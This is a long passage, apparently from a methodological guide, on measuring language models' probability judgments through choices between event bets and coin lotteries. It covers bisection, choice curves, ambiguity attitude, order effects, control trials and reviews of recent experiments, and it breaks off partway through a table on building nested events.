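Staël von Holstein and Matheson liked the wheel partly because it shows the chance of losing next to the chance of winning. They considered it most useful for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, since people cannot easily tell very small sectors apart. For rarer events they suggested comparisons with known chances, such as ten heads in a row or a particular poker hand. These comparisons only help if the person knows the odds or can work them out. Anyone can work out the chance of ten heads in a row by halving ten times, but few people know that a royal flush comes up once in 649,740 five-card deals.

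An interviewer can also keep the wheel fixed and change the event, for example by raising the budget figure until the expert is indifferent. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* describes an experiment comparing the two approaches. Keeping the event fixed and finding its probability gave slightly but consistently better estimates, took a little less time and was more popular with participants. This method also suits coherence tests, in which the tester chooses the events in advance and needs a probability for each.

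Most of the people Staël von Holstein and Matheson interviewed found it hard to put a number on their judgment, which is a good reason to ask people about bets instead. This reason is weaker for language models, which usually give a number when asked. The stronger reason to offer models lotteries is to check whether their choices match the numbers they give.

### Real and hypothetical prizes

Economists usually pay participants in such experiments according to their answers, and try to design the payment so that honest answers earn the most. Under a popular design, the quadratic scoring rule, a participant who reports a probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. A report of 3/4 earns 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it does not, whereas a report of 1/2 earns 0.75 either way. This gives people who dislike risk a reason to report a probability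 closer to 1/2 than they believe. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout calculate in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (2012) that one such person would report 34% when they believed 30%, and 66% when they believed 70%.

Their remedy is to reward participants with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Suppose a participant reports a 30% chance that a ball drawn from a cage will be red. If it is red, they get a 51% chance of winning $50, and if it is white, a 91% chance. If they believe the 30% they reported, their overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 79%, which is higher than any other report would give them. A report of 50%, for example, would give them 75%. Because there is only one fixed prize, as in the coin lottery, the best report doesn't depend on the participant's attitude to risk. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, people rewarded this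 way gave average reports that matched the beliefs of people paid in money, after the researchers corrected the second group's reports for risk aversion.

Harrison and colleagues also list other mechanisms, including one by Karni (2009) that asks for the matching probability directly. The participant names a probability, and the experimenter draws another at random. If the drawn probability is higher, the participant plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they get the bet on the event. Someone who believes the event has a 60% chance but names 80% does worse whenever the draw falls between the two, because they get a bet they believe has a 60% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a higher chance.

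Betting for real prizes is hard to arrange with a language model because a chatbot has no use for $50 and its session usually ends before anyone knows whether it rained. Developers could reward good bets during training, but that training might change the model the tester wants to measure. Testers therefore usually describe a hypothetical prize.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson also used a hypothetical prize, offering human experts $1,000 in one of their betting games. The derivation above only requires the model to choose as someone who wanted the prize would. A tester can check this by offering it a choice between a lottery that wins three-quarters of the time and one that wins a quarter of the time. A model that doesn't reliably choose the first isn't trying to win, or hasn't understood the bets. Even if it passes, the model may not have thought about the event as carefully as it would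 if something depended on its answer.

### The procedure

1. Fix the event and the rule that settles it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe a "clairvoyance test", which asks whether a clairvoyant could give the answer without asking what the question means. "Rain in Boston tomorrow" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much rain, at which weather station and between which hours.
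2. Write a coin lottery with the same prize and the same payment date. List the winning results and say how many results are possible, so that the model doesn't have to work out the chance of winning.
3. Put each choice in a separate-context query. A model that can see its earlier choices may try to be consistent with them.
4. Swap the order of the options in half the queries, along with any letters that label them. Let tails win in half the lotteries too, since some models favour heads.
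5. Start with a lottery that wins half the time. If the model mostly prefers the event, try three-quarters, and if it mostly prefers the lottery, try one quarter. Keep halving the remaining range in this way, which is known as *bisection*.
6. Repeat every choice, perhaps 20 times, and include lotteries on both sides of the point where the model's preference changes.
7. Fit a curve to the share of choices that favour the event, and find the lottery at which this share is 50%.

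A query might read:

> Choose one of two bets. Each pays $100 on 16 March if you win and nothing if you lose. You want to win the $100.
>
> Bet A: You win if the weather station at Boston's Logan Airport records at least 1 mm of rain between midnight and midnight on 14 March.
>
> Bet B: A computer simulates three flips of a fair coin. You win if they come up HHH, HHT or HTH. These are 3 of 8 equally likely results.
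>
> Reply with A or B only.

Three flips have 2³ = 8 equally likely results, so naming k of them as winners gives a k/8 chance of winning. With n flips there are 2ⁿ results, and the lottery can represent any multiple of 1/2ⁿ. Five flips allow steps of about 3 percentage points, and seven allow steps of less than 1 point. For a very rare event, the lottery can require ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1/1024, or just under 0.1%.

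Each extra flip allows one more round of bisection. If a model were perfectly consistent, one query per round would be enough, and seven rounds would narrow the matching probability to a range less than 1 percentage point wide. The list of winning results for seven flips can be very long, so an equivalent device, such as a lottery with 128 numbered tickets, is easier to describe.

Giving the lottery only one prize makes the bets easier to compare, because when both pay $100 or nothing, they differ only in the chance of winning. More prizes can make the better bet hard to recognize. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) in which most people chose the worse of two lotteries with three prizes each. The better lottery gave at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, but the choice was complicated enough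 that people missed this.

Real models are not perfectly consistent, which is why steps 6 and 7 are necessary. A common choice curve is

share choosing the event = 1 / (1 + exp((p − m) / s)),

where p is the lottery's chance of winning and m is the matching probability. The value of s describes how gradually the model switches from the event to the lottery. When s is close to zero, the model nearly always chooses the event if p is below m and nearly always chooses the lottery if p is above it.

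Counting how often a model says "yes" gives results that depend on temperature. This method avoids that problem for one-letter answers. Temperature changes how often a model picks A or B, but if the network gives both letters the same raw score, the model picks them equally often at every temperature. So for a given wording and order of options, temperature makes the curve steeper or flatter without moving its 50% point.

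This no longer holds if the model reasons before it answers, because temperature also affects the reasoning. A model that reasons may also write "rain is about 40% likely, which is more than 3 in 8, so A". Its choice then follows from a stated probability and provides little independent evidence about the model's beliefs. Testers should report whether the model was free to reason, and read the reasoning if they can.

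### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the procedure for rain in Boston with 20 queries per lottery and gets these invented results:

| Winning results out of 8 | Lottery's chance of winning | Model chose the rain bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 19 of 20 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 of 20 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1 of 20 |

The tester began at 0.5, where the model mostly chose the lottery, and moved down to 0.25, where it mostly chose the bet on rain. At 0.375 it still mostly chose the bet on rain, so the matching probability lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The tester then added the 0.625 lottery to better estimate the curve's shape.

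The simplest estimate draws a straight line between the two middle results. The model would be indifferent at 10 choices out of 20, and going from 14 to 10 covers four-ninths of the drop from 14 to 5. The matching probability is therefore

0.375 + (4/9) × 0.125 ≈ 0.43.

Fitting the curve to all four results also gives m ≈ 0.43, with s ≈ 0.06. The standard error of m is about 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.39 to 0.47. This interval accounts only for randomness in the model's answers to these queries. Describing the rain or the coins differently could shift the whole curve.

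The rain example took 80 calls to the model. A direct question takes one call, but the fairer comparison is with the average of 20 direct questions asked in separate sessions. Lotteries need more calls because each reply shows only which of two bets the model prefers, while a percentage given in reply to a direct question is already an estimate. The same design would take 480 calls for a coherence test with six events. If the software can read token probabilities, a tester can replace each set of 20 calls with two, one for each order of the options, which reduces the rain example to eight calls.

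### Control trials

A matching probability of 0.43 for rain could come from the model's estimate of the chance of rain or from a quirk in how it handles the bets. To separate these explanations, the tester can run the same procedure on an event with a known probability, such as a fair die showing 1 or 2. The matching probability should be close to 1/3. If it is 0.40, the procedure is off by about 7 points in this case, so a 7-point gap between the model's matching and stated probabilities for rain is weak evidence of a real difference.

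Several controls are better than one, since an error at 1/3 may be absent or reversed at 2/3. The controls should be devices whose probabilities are obvious, because if one requires difficult arithmetic, a wrong result could just mean that the model miscalculated.

Neth's method suggests another control, checking that the model treats the coin results as equally likely. The tester can offer the model a choice between a prize on HTH and the same prize on HHH. The model might assign a higher probability to the mixed sequence because it looks more random, as many people do. In that case, its probability for three of the eight results may not be 3/8, even if the prompt gives that figure.

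Controls like these check the wording, the order of the options and the model's understanding of chance. They can't reveal the model's attitude to ambiguity, because both bets in a control have known probabilities.

### Using lotteries to price "likely"

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used this kind of matching to find the numerical probabilities that models treat as equal to phrases such as "likely". One option gave a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The other described the chance with one of 14 phrases, such as "likely to win $100". They gave each model every pair of options 256 times, for a total of 35,840 choices. For each phrase, they then used linear interpolation between neighbouring results to find the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time.

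The table shows five of the phrases for all seven models, in percent. The last row gives the human values that Wang and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Model | Almost certain | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 58.0 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.8 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 67.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 19.9 |
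| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 97.5 | 67.8 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 97.2 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| People | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 25 |

The values at the top of the scale support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models broadly agree on the order of the phrases and that their values are roughly in line with human ones, but much of the rest of the scale does not. The models' values for "likely" range from 4.8% to 65%, all well below the human value of 80%. Qwen2.5-7B's value for "likely" is even lower than its value for "unlikely".

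Some of the lowest and highest numbers are less precise than they look. No lottery offered less than a 5% chance or more than a 95% chance, so the experiment could not locate a switching point outside that range. The values there are consistent with assuming that a model would never choose a 0% lottery and would always choose a 100% one. If so, 2.5% means that the model chose the 5% lottery every time, and its true switching point could be anywhere below 5%. Lotteries based on five or more coin flips could have narrowed this down.

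By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-7B's 4.8% for "likely" would mean that it chose the 5% lottery in only about 52% of trials. It may have been choosing almost at random, in which case 4.8% is not a meaningful matching probability for the phrase. Wang and colleagues found a clearer case with longer and less grammatical phrases, such as "It's undoubtedly to win $100". As the stated chance rose, Qwen2.5-7B switched back and forth between the options. Its choice curve crossed 50% several times, so there was no single matching probability. A tester should therefore plot the choices before fitting a curve that assumes only one crossing.

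The design differs from the procedure above in ways that could affect the results. The prompt template listed the stated chance first and labelled it K, so a preference for the first option or for that letter would have shifted every value. Wang and colleagues also showed the model up to 15 of its earlier decisions, so the choices were apparently not independent. They required the five open models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but told them not to calculate expected values. When two bets have the same prize, comparing expected values amounts to comparing probabilities, so this instruction may have discouraged the comparison that the method relies on.

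The values from coin lotteries also differ from the answers models give to direct questions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, models asked to translate phrases into numbers gave most phrases higher values than people did, whereas most of the lottery values are lower than people's. A tendency to avoid vague bets could explain the difference, but so could the different models, prompts and human benchmarks.

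Wang and colleagues then tested whether these values held for other bets. They first modeled each language model's choices between numerical bets using prospect theory, which describes people as weighing losses more heavily than gains and distorting probabilities. Then they replaced the numbers with phrases and fitted the theory again. With phrases in the riskier option, Qwen2.5-32B's loss-aversion parameter rose from 1.21 to 2.01. They take this as evidence that phrases and numbers with the same meaning can lead to different choices.

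However, the phrases did not always mean the same as the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model's earlier choices implied a probability of 46%. Wang and colleagues rescaled each pair of phrases so that their probabilities added to 100%, but this only lowers "somewhat likely" to 32%. The model may have behaved differently partly because the bets had changed.

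### Bets that vary the payoff

Some tests keep the events fixed and change how much a bet pays. The blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes one involving a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A pays 50 if the die lands on a prime number, and bet B pays a varying amount, b, if it does not. For a player who cares only about average winnings, the bets are equal when 50·P(prime) = b·(1 − P(prime)), so the payoff at which a model switches implies a probability of

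P(prime) = b / (50 + b).

There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the true probability is 16.8%, and a model should switch at a payoff of about 10. The models had to choose without reasoning, and most did badly. Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing bet B until the implied probability was around 0.0001, which corresponds to a payoff of about 0.005. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 instead overestimated the number of primes. When asked directly for the probability, still without reasoning, all the models gave answers close to it.

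Claude Sonnet 4 probably chose the bet more likely to win and paid little attention to the prize amounts. This would be sensible if the prizes were equal, but here a model has to multiply each probability by its payoff and compare the results. The poor implied probabilities may therefore reflect the models' arithmetic more than their knowledge of primes.

Varying the payoff also makes the estimate depend again on how the player values money. A player who knows that the true probability is 16.8% but values money by its square root would switch at a payoff of about 2, and the formula would put their probability at 3.9%. The prompt told the models to maximise their expected winnings, which should prevent this error if they obey, but a tester can't be sure from the choices alone that they did. A coin-lottery version would pay 50 for a prime and 50 for, say, three heads in a row, so the model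 would only have to judge which is more likely.

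## Why the matching lottery can differ from the model's probability

A matching probability equals a model's probability for an event only if the model treats known and unknown chances alike, values the prize equally whether or not the event happens, and understands the bets. If any of these conditions fails, the two probabilities can differ greatly. Some failures also make coherent beliefs look incoherent in lottery tests.

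### Ambiguity attitude

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should give black a probability below 1/3, which leaves more than 1/3 for yellow. "Red or yellow" then has a probability above 2/3, so they should prefer it to "black or yellow", which has exactly 2/3. People choose "black or yellow" instead, apparently because they know its chance of winning, as they do with red.

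Economists usually call this pattern *ambiguity aversion* and treat it as a bias. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) describes two other interpretations. Ellsberg defended the choices as a reasonable response to poor information, while the philosopher Isaac Levi thought people need not have a complete ranking of the bets. If Levi's account fits a forecaster, there may be no exact matching probability, only a range of lotteries that the forecaster can't rank against the event.

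A coin lottery creates the same contrast as the urn, because the prompt gives the coin's chances but not the event's. A model that avoids unknown chances will sometimes choose the coin even when it assigns the event a higher probability, so its matching probability will be too low.

Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, found that participants in a small experiment perceived almost as much ambiguity in bets on the German stock exchange as in bets on an Ellsberg urn. People's attitudes to ambiguity vary a lot. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, one with a known one-third chance of paying and two with unknown chances. The average person was mildly averse to ambiguity, but a theory of ambiguity aversion was the better fit for only 43% of them, while a theory with one fixed set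 of probabilities was the better fit for 45%. Even if language models pick up such attitudes from human text, a tester couldn't correct for them with a single figure taken from studies of people.

Aversion is also only half of the pattern. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, describe experiments in which people avoid ambiguous bets on likely events but seek out ambiguous bets on unlikely ones, as if every bet were closer to fifty-fifty than it is. A linear model can represent both tendencies:

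m(E) = τ + σP(E),

where m(E) is the matching probability and P(E) is strictly between 0 and 1. An agent with no ambiguity attitude has τ = 0 and σ = 1. A smaller σ means that the matching probability responds less to changes in the agent's belief.

Suppose τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.8, and the agent has coherent beliefs about tomorrow's rain:

| Event | Probability | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
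| At least 10 mm | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| At least 1 mm but less than 10 mm | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Less than 1 mm | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| At least 1 mm | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| At least 10 mm, or less than 1 mm | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Less than 10 mm | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The two ways of getting at least 1 mm have matching probabilities that add up to 0.50, but the event "at least 1 mm" has a matching probability of only 0.45. A tester who took these numbers for beliefs would report a failure of additivity that isn't there. The size of the gap doesn't depend on the beliefs, because for any two exclusive events A and B that don't cover every possibility,

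m(A) + m(B) − m(A or B) = τ.

Each further slice adds another τ, so cutting the same event into four slices instead of two would raise the gap from 0.05 to 0.15. The matching probability m still rises with P whenever σ is positive, so this kind of ambiguity attitude can't explain why a model's matching probability would be reliably higher for at least 10 mm of rain than for at least 1 mm.

The distortion is proportionally largest for rare events. An event with a probability of 0.01 would have a matching probability of 0.058, nearly six times as high. Baillon and colleagues recommend measuring ambiguity attitudes using events with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, partly because people's choices about very unlikely events are irregular.

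### Measuring the attitude without knowing the beliefs

To correct a matching probability, the tester needs τ and σ. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, showed how to find them without first knowing the agent's beliefs. Their method uses the six events in the table, which are three exclusive events that cover every possibility and the three pairs that can be made from them. Whatever the agent believes, the probabilities of the single events average 1/3 and those of the pairs average 2/3.

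Let m_s be the average matching probability of the single events and m_c that of the pairs. In the example, m_s = 0.95/3 ≈ 0.317 and m_c = 1.75/3 ≈ 0.583. The two indices are

aversion: b = 1 − m_c − m_s = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1,

insensitivity: a = 3[1/3 − (m_c − m_s)] = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

For an agent with no ambiguity attitude, the two averages add up to 1 and differ by 1/3, so both indices are zero. In the linear model, b = 1 − 2τ − σ and a = 1 − σ. The tester can therefore calculate σ = 1 − a = 0.8 and τ = (a − b)/2 = 0.05, and then each belief as (m − τ)/σ. For at least 10 mm of rain, the belief is (0.21 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.2.

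The method assumes that the beliefs are coherent, so it can't fully test whether they are. An agent with no ambiguity attitude whose beliefs were 0.21, 0.29, 0.45 and so on would make the same choices as the agent in the example. The six numbers do allow a partial test. If the linear model is right and the beliefs are coherent, the matching probabilities of an event and its complement must have the same sum for every pair, and in the table all three sums are 0.90. Unequal sums would mean that the beliefs are incoherent or that the linear model is wrong. Equal sums don't prove coherence, because beliefs that are incoherent in a regular enough way also produce them.

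An ambiguity attitude measured on one kind of event may not apply to another. Baillon and colleagues (2021) show this by numbering the balls in Ellsberg's urn from 1 to 90 and giving the red balls the first 30 numbers. Bets on red, on an odd ball that isn't red and on an even ball that isn't red each have a known 1/3 chance of winning, so they reveal no ambiguity attitude, but bets on red, black and yellow in the same urn do reveal one. A tester who wants to correct a model's matching probabilities for rain should therefore measure the indices on rain, not on urns or share prices.

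The test conditions can also affect which lottery matches. In the 2018 experiment, Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure made people less sensitive to likelihood but no more averse to ambiguity. Forbidding a language model to reason before it chooses might have a similar effect, though that is only an analogy.

For a yes/no event with no natural third outcome, Schmidt's *mixing bets* offer another check. The tester picks a number q and offers three options:

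- a lottery that wins with probability q, but only if the event happens
- a lottery that wins with probability 1 − q, but only if the event does not happen
- a lottery that wins with probability q(1 − q) in either case

If the agent gives the event a probability p, the bet on the event wins with probability pq, the bet against it with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the unconditional lottery with probability q(1 − q). One of the two bets is always at least as good as the unconditional lottery, so an agent with a single probability never needs that lottery. But an agent may think that the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 40% and judge each bet by its worst case. At q = 0.7, its worst-case chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it bets on rain and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if it bets against rain, while the unconditional lottery wins with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This agent takes the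 unconditional lottery, and does so whenever 1 − q is strictly between 0.2 and 0.4. Mixing bets detect an aversion to ambiguity but not a liking for it, and they require the model to understand lotteries with two stages of chance.

The simplest remedy is to avoid comparing a bet with a known chance to one with an unknown chance. In the comparison that Neth takes from Savage, both bets are on uncertain events, so an attitude to ambiguity affects both. This method can show to which event the model assigns a higher probability, but getting a number requires a further set of reference events.

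### Urn bets with GPT-4o and Claude

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave 30 urn gambles with prizes from $0 to $3 to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight gambles gave the exact number of balls of each colour, 12 gave limits such as "at least 15 are black", and ten gave the number for only one colour, as in Ellsberg's urn. Each model first wrote an assessment of every gamble and then chose among two to four of them at a time. It made 300 choices at each of five temperatures, with each problem presented three times with the options in different positions.

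Helzner summarised the choices with a sensitivity parameter, α. The log-odds of choosing one gamble over another equal α times the difference in their expected utility, so a model with α = 0 chooses at random and a model with a very high α almost always takes the better gamble. GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to about 52 at temperature 1.5. If two gambles differ by 0.02 on Helzner's utility scale, GPT-4o would choose the better one 90% of the time at the lower temperature and 74% of the time at the higher one. Claude's α went up and down without a clear trend.

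Helzner puts the probability that sensitivity declines with temperature at 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Claude. This difference is less certain than it looks, because only GPT-4o was tested at a temperature of 1.5. Claude's interface stops at 1. An earlier report on the GPT-4o experiment, Helzner's *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), repeats the calculation without the 1.5 setting and gives a probability of 0.77 for GPT-4o, the same as Claude's.

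Helzner stresses that none of this shows whether either model is averse to ambiguity. The analysis combines gambles with known and unknown chances, and it allows the model's beliefs to take almost any values. If a model avoids an ambiguous urn, the fitted beliefs can become more pessimistic about that urn. Any avoidance that pessimism can't explain lowers α and looks like randomness. So the analysis can't separate an ambiguity attitude from distorted beliefs or noise.

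A matching experiment on one of Helzner's urns could be a better test for ambiguity aversion. The urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are an unknown mixture of black and yellow. The tester would find the matching probability for a prize on black and, in separate sessions, for the same prize on yellow. Coherent probabilities for the two colours must add up to 2/3, whatever the model believes about the mixture. If the matching probabilities for black and yellow add up to 0.55, and the one for red is close to 1/3, ambiguity aversion becomes a plausible explanation. Incoherent beliefs about the two colours could also explain the low total, and asking the model directly for their probabilities would help to check.

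### Prizes that are worth less if the event happens

A forecaster in a country with high inflation thinks there is a 30% chance that prices will double within a year. A tester offers a choice between two bets that pay 100 units of local currency at the end of the year, one if prices double and the other if a coin lottery wins. The money will buy only half as much if prices have doubled, so the bet on prices is less attractive than its probability suggests.

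To see how much this matters, let v_E be what the prize adds to the forecaster's welfare if the event happens, and v_N what it adds if the event does not happen. The bet on the event wins only when the event happens, so its expected gain is P·v_E. A lottery with winning probability m can win in either case, so its expected gain is m[P·v_E + (1 − P)v_N]. Setting the two equal gives

m = P·v_E / [P·v_E + (1 − P)v_N].

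With P = 0.3, v_E = 1/2 and v_N = 1, the matching probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) ≈ 0.18. If money were worthless after a nuclear war, the matching probability for a war would be zero, however likely the forecaster thought it was.

Caring about the event doesn't by itself cause this distortion. Rain may delight a farmer in a drought, but if an extra $100 is worth the same to the farmer in wet and dry years, v_E equals v_N and the matching probability is correct. The distortion arises when rain also makes the farmer richer and the extra $100 less useful.

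Coherence tests can't detect this fault, because the distorted probabilities are still coherent. The matching probability for prices *not* doubling is 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82, which still sums to 1 with the matching probability for doubling. Matching probabilities are coherent for any set of events, because each is that event's share of a fixed total, in which every outcome is weighted by its probability times the value of the prize in that outcome. Choices for this one prize also can't separate the probability from the prize's value, since only their product affects what the forecaster chooses.

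A tester can check whether the value of money is affecting the answer by changing the prize. If the matching probability rises from 0.18 to 0.30 when the prize becomes a fixed basket of groceries, the value of the money distorted the first figure. A language model has no use for either prize, but it may choose as a person in the described situation would. Points in a game are a safer prize for most events, as long as nothing in the prompt suggests that they are worth more in one outcome than in the other.

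### Option order and described risk

Language models can also choose an option because it comes first or because its label is A. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a sharp divide between models in how strongly the order of options affects them. They asked 20 models, some of them intermediate training versions, to choose between two gambles with stated probabilities, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain. They presented three pairs of gambles as gains and as losses, with the options in both orders, and asked every question ten times. They also gave the gambles to 360 people.

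Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly the same choices in either order, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often changed theirs. Among the seven commercial models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. Comparisons between open models that share much of their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

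Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for general conclusions about risk, and some of them were almost ties. For example, a 33% chance of $100 is worth $33 on average, and a 34% chance of $96 is worth $32.64. Near-ties are the relevant case here, though, because the matching procedure is designed to find lotteries that the model treats as about equal to the event. When the options are that close, even a small effect of their order can change which one the model chooses.

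Using both orders equally often removes the order bias if the effect is equally strong in both directions. Suppose a model has a matching probability of 0.43 for rain and a choice curve with s = 0.06, and that the log-odds of choosing the rain bet rise by 1 when it comes first and fall by 1 when it comes second. The curve then crosses 50% at 0.43 + 0.06 = 0.49 if the rain bet is always first, and at 0.37 if it is always second. Pooling equal numbers of both orders puts the crossing back at 0.43.

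A much stronger preference for the first option makes the pooled results useless. If coming first adds 5 to the log-odds, the model switches at 0.73 in one order and 0.13 in the other. For lotteries well inside that range, it takes whichever option comes first, so the pooled share stays near 50% and the point where a fitted curve crosses 50% depends on random variation. This can look like indifference over a wide range of lotteries, so testers should plot the two orders separately before combining them. If the first option is always labeled A, swapping the bets also cancels any preference for the label. Testers can separate the effects of label and position by varying them independently.

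Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Commercial conversational models then moved much further from maximising their expected payoff, while commercial reasoning models usually moved only a little. This is not a clean test of ambiguity attitude, because the first version gave every probability and a history leaves some uncertainty about the underlying chance. But it shows that a model can handle stated chances well and estimated ones badly. In a matching experiment, the prompt states the coin's chance, but the model must estimate the chance of rain. A die or a marked deck is therefore an incomplete control, and it would be useful to add an event that the prompt describes only through a record of past outcomes.

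Asking for a reason can change the choice too. Most conversational models behaved more like the payoff-maximising agent when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. The tester should use the same instruction about explanations for every lottery and event.

### Refusals, misread coins and random choices

A model may refuse to bet or answer that both options have merits. This was rare in Helzner's urn experiments, where GPT-4o gave one unusable answer in 1,500 and Claude gave none, but it is probably more common when the event is a death or a terrorist attack.

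How the tester counts refusals can determine the result. Suppose that, in 20 queries against a lottery with a 0.375 chance of winning, a model chooses the event nine times and the lottery three times, and refuses eight times. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the model chose the event 75% of the time, so its matching probability is above 0.375. If the tester counts every reply other than "event" as a choice of the lottery, the model chose the event only 45% of the time, and its matching probability appears to be below 0.375. Leaving refusals out is better, but it is still misleading if the model refuses more often when it would otherwise choose the event. The tester should report the refusal rate for each lottery and try a wording without gambling, such as a choice between two rules for awarding a prize to someone else.

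A different kind of error occurs when the model misreads the coin description. A lottery that "wins unless two flips both come up tails" has a 75% chance of winning, but a model might see "two flips" and "tails" and treat it as a 50% chance. If that model gives rain a 60% probability, it will choose the rain bet, and the tester will wrongly conclude that its probability for rain is above 75%.

If a model misreads some lotteries but not others, its choice curve can go back up where it should keep falling. The tester can check for this by describing the same chance in several ways, such as three of the four possible results of two coin flips and 75 of 100 numbered tickets, and comparing how often the model chooses the event over each version. Asking for the lottery's chance of winning in a separate session also helps, although a model that answers correctly may still misread the coins when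 it has to choose quickly. If the descriptions give different results, numbered tickets are the safest choice.

Even a model that understands everything may choose partly at random. If it guesses on 40% of queries and picks each option equally often when it guesses, its choice curve will run from 80% down to 20% instead of from 100% to 0%. The 50% point doesn't move unless the guesses favour one option, for example because the model chooses the coin when in doubt.

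Random choice always makes the estimate of the matching probability m less precise. When all the lotteries have probabilities close to m, the standard error is about 2s/√N for N queries. With 80 queries, it is 0.013 if s = 0.06 but 0.067 if s = 0.3. Lowering the temperature helps with one-letter answers, but it doesn't help if the model's preference changes with every small change of wording.

Random answers can also look like an ambiguity attitude. If a model guesses on every query, a simple bisection that starts at 0.5 produces a different matching probability each time, averaging about 0.5 for every event. With 0.5 for every event, the aversion index is 0 and the insensitivity index is 1, the same values as for an agent that treats likely and unlikely events alike. Before interpreting a high insensitivity index, the tester should check that the model's choices change reliably as the lottery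 improves.

### When the model writes down a number first

If a reasoning model writes down a probability for rain and compares it with the lottery's chance of winning, the lottery gives almost no information beyond what a direct question would.

If the model always compares its written number correctly with the lottery, the share of rain choices at each lottery is the share of written numbers above that lottery's chance of winning. The slope of the choice curve then measures how much the numbers vary between sessions. Suppose the model writes 55% in six of 20 sessions, 60% in ten and 65% in four. It chooses rain in all 20 sessions against a 0.5 lottery, in 14 against a lottery with 9 winning results out of 16, and in four against one with 10 out of 16. A straight line between the last two results crosses 50% at about 0.59, close to the 59.5% average of the written numbers.

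In this case the model has replaced the uncertain event with a number before comparing the bets, so a close match between the matching probability and the stated probability is not evidence that two independent methods agree. For the same reason, it would not be surprising if the model showed no ambiguity attitude. A mismatch would still be informative, because it could mean that the model makes mistakes in the comparison or writes a different number when a prize is at stake.

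The most direct check is to read the reasoning and count how often a probability for the event appears before the choice. If the provider hides the reasoning or shows only a summary, the tester can look for evidence of such a probability in the choices. Because models favour round numbers, a model that writes 60% in its reasoning and compares the lottery with that figure will change its choice abruptly between lotteries of 59% and 61%, and hardly at all between 56% and 59%. Lotteries with 100 numbered tickets make this easy to test.

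To get choices that don't depend on a written number, the tester can turn reasoning off and require a one-letter answer. These choices are likely to be noisier, because in Ge and colleagues' experiment the models that weren't trained to reason were the ones whose choices depended on the order of the options. It is therefore best to run the lotteries both with and without reasoning and report the results separately.

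## Building nested bets and measuring incoherence

A coherence test needs events whose logical relations are certain. The safest way to get them is to list the finest outcomes that matter and build every event from those. For example, a tester could divide tomorrow's rainfall at one weather station into four ranges: less than 1 mm, from 1 mm to just under 5 mm, from 5 mm to just under 10 mm, and 10 mm or more. Exactly one of these outcomes, called the *atoms* of the test, will happen. An event is any group of atoms. "At least 5 mm" contains the top two atoms and "at least 1 mm" contains the top three, so the first event implies the second.

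Andrews and Sarkar used this construction for stock returns. Four ranges have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, and leaving out the empty set and the full set gives 14 events. With four ranges per day, the number of atoms grows from 16 for two days to 256 for four, so for longer periods they asked only about selected combinations, such as a rise on one day and a fall on another.

The table shows four common ways to build related events, with a mistake to avoid for each.

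| Construction | Wider event | Narrower event | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 1 mm of rain | At least 10 mm of rain | Naming a different station or day |
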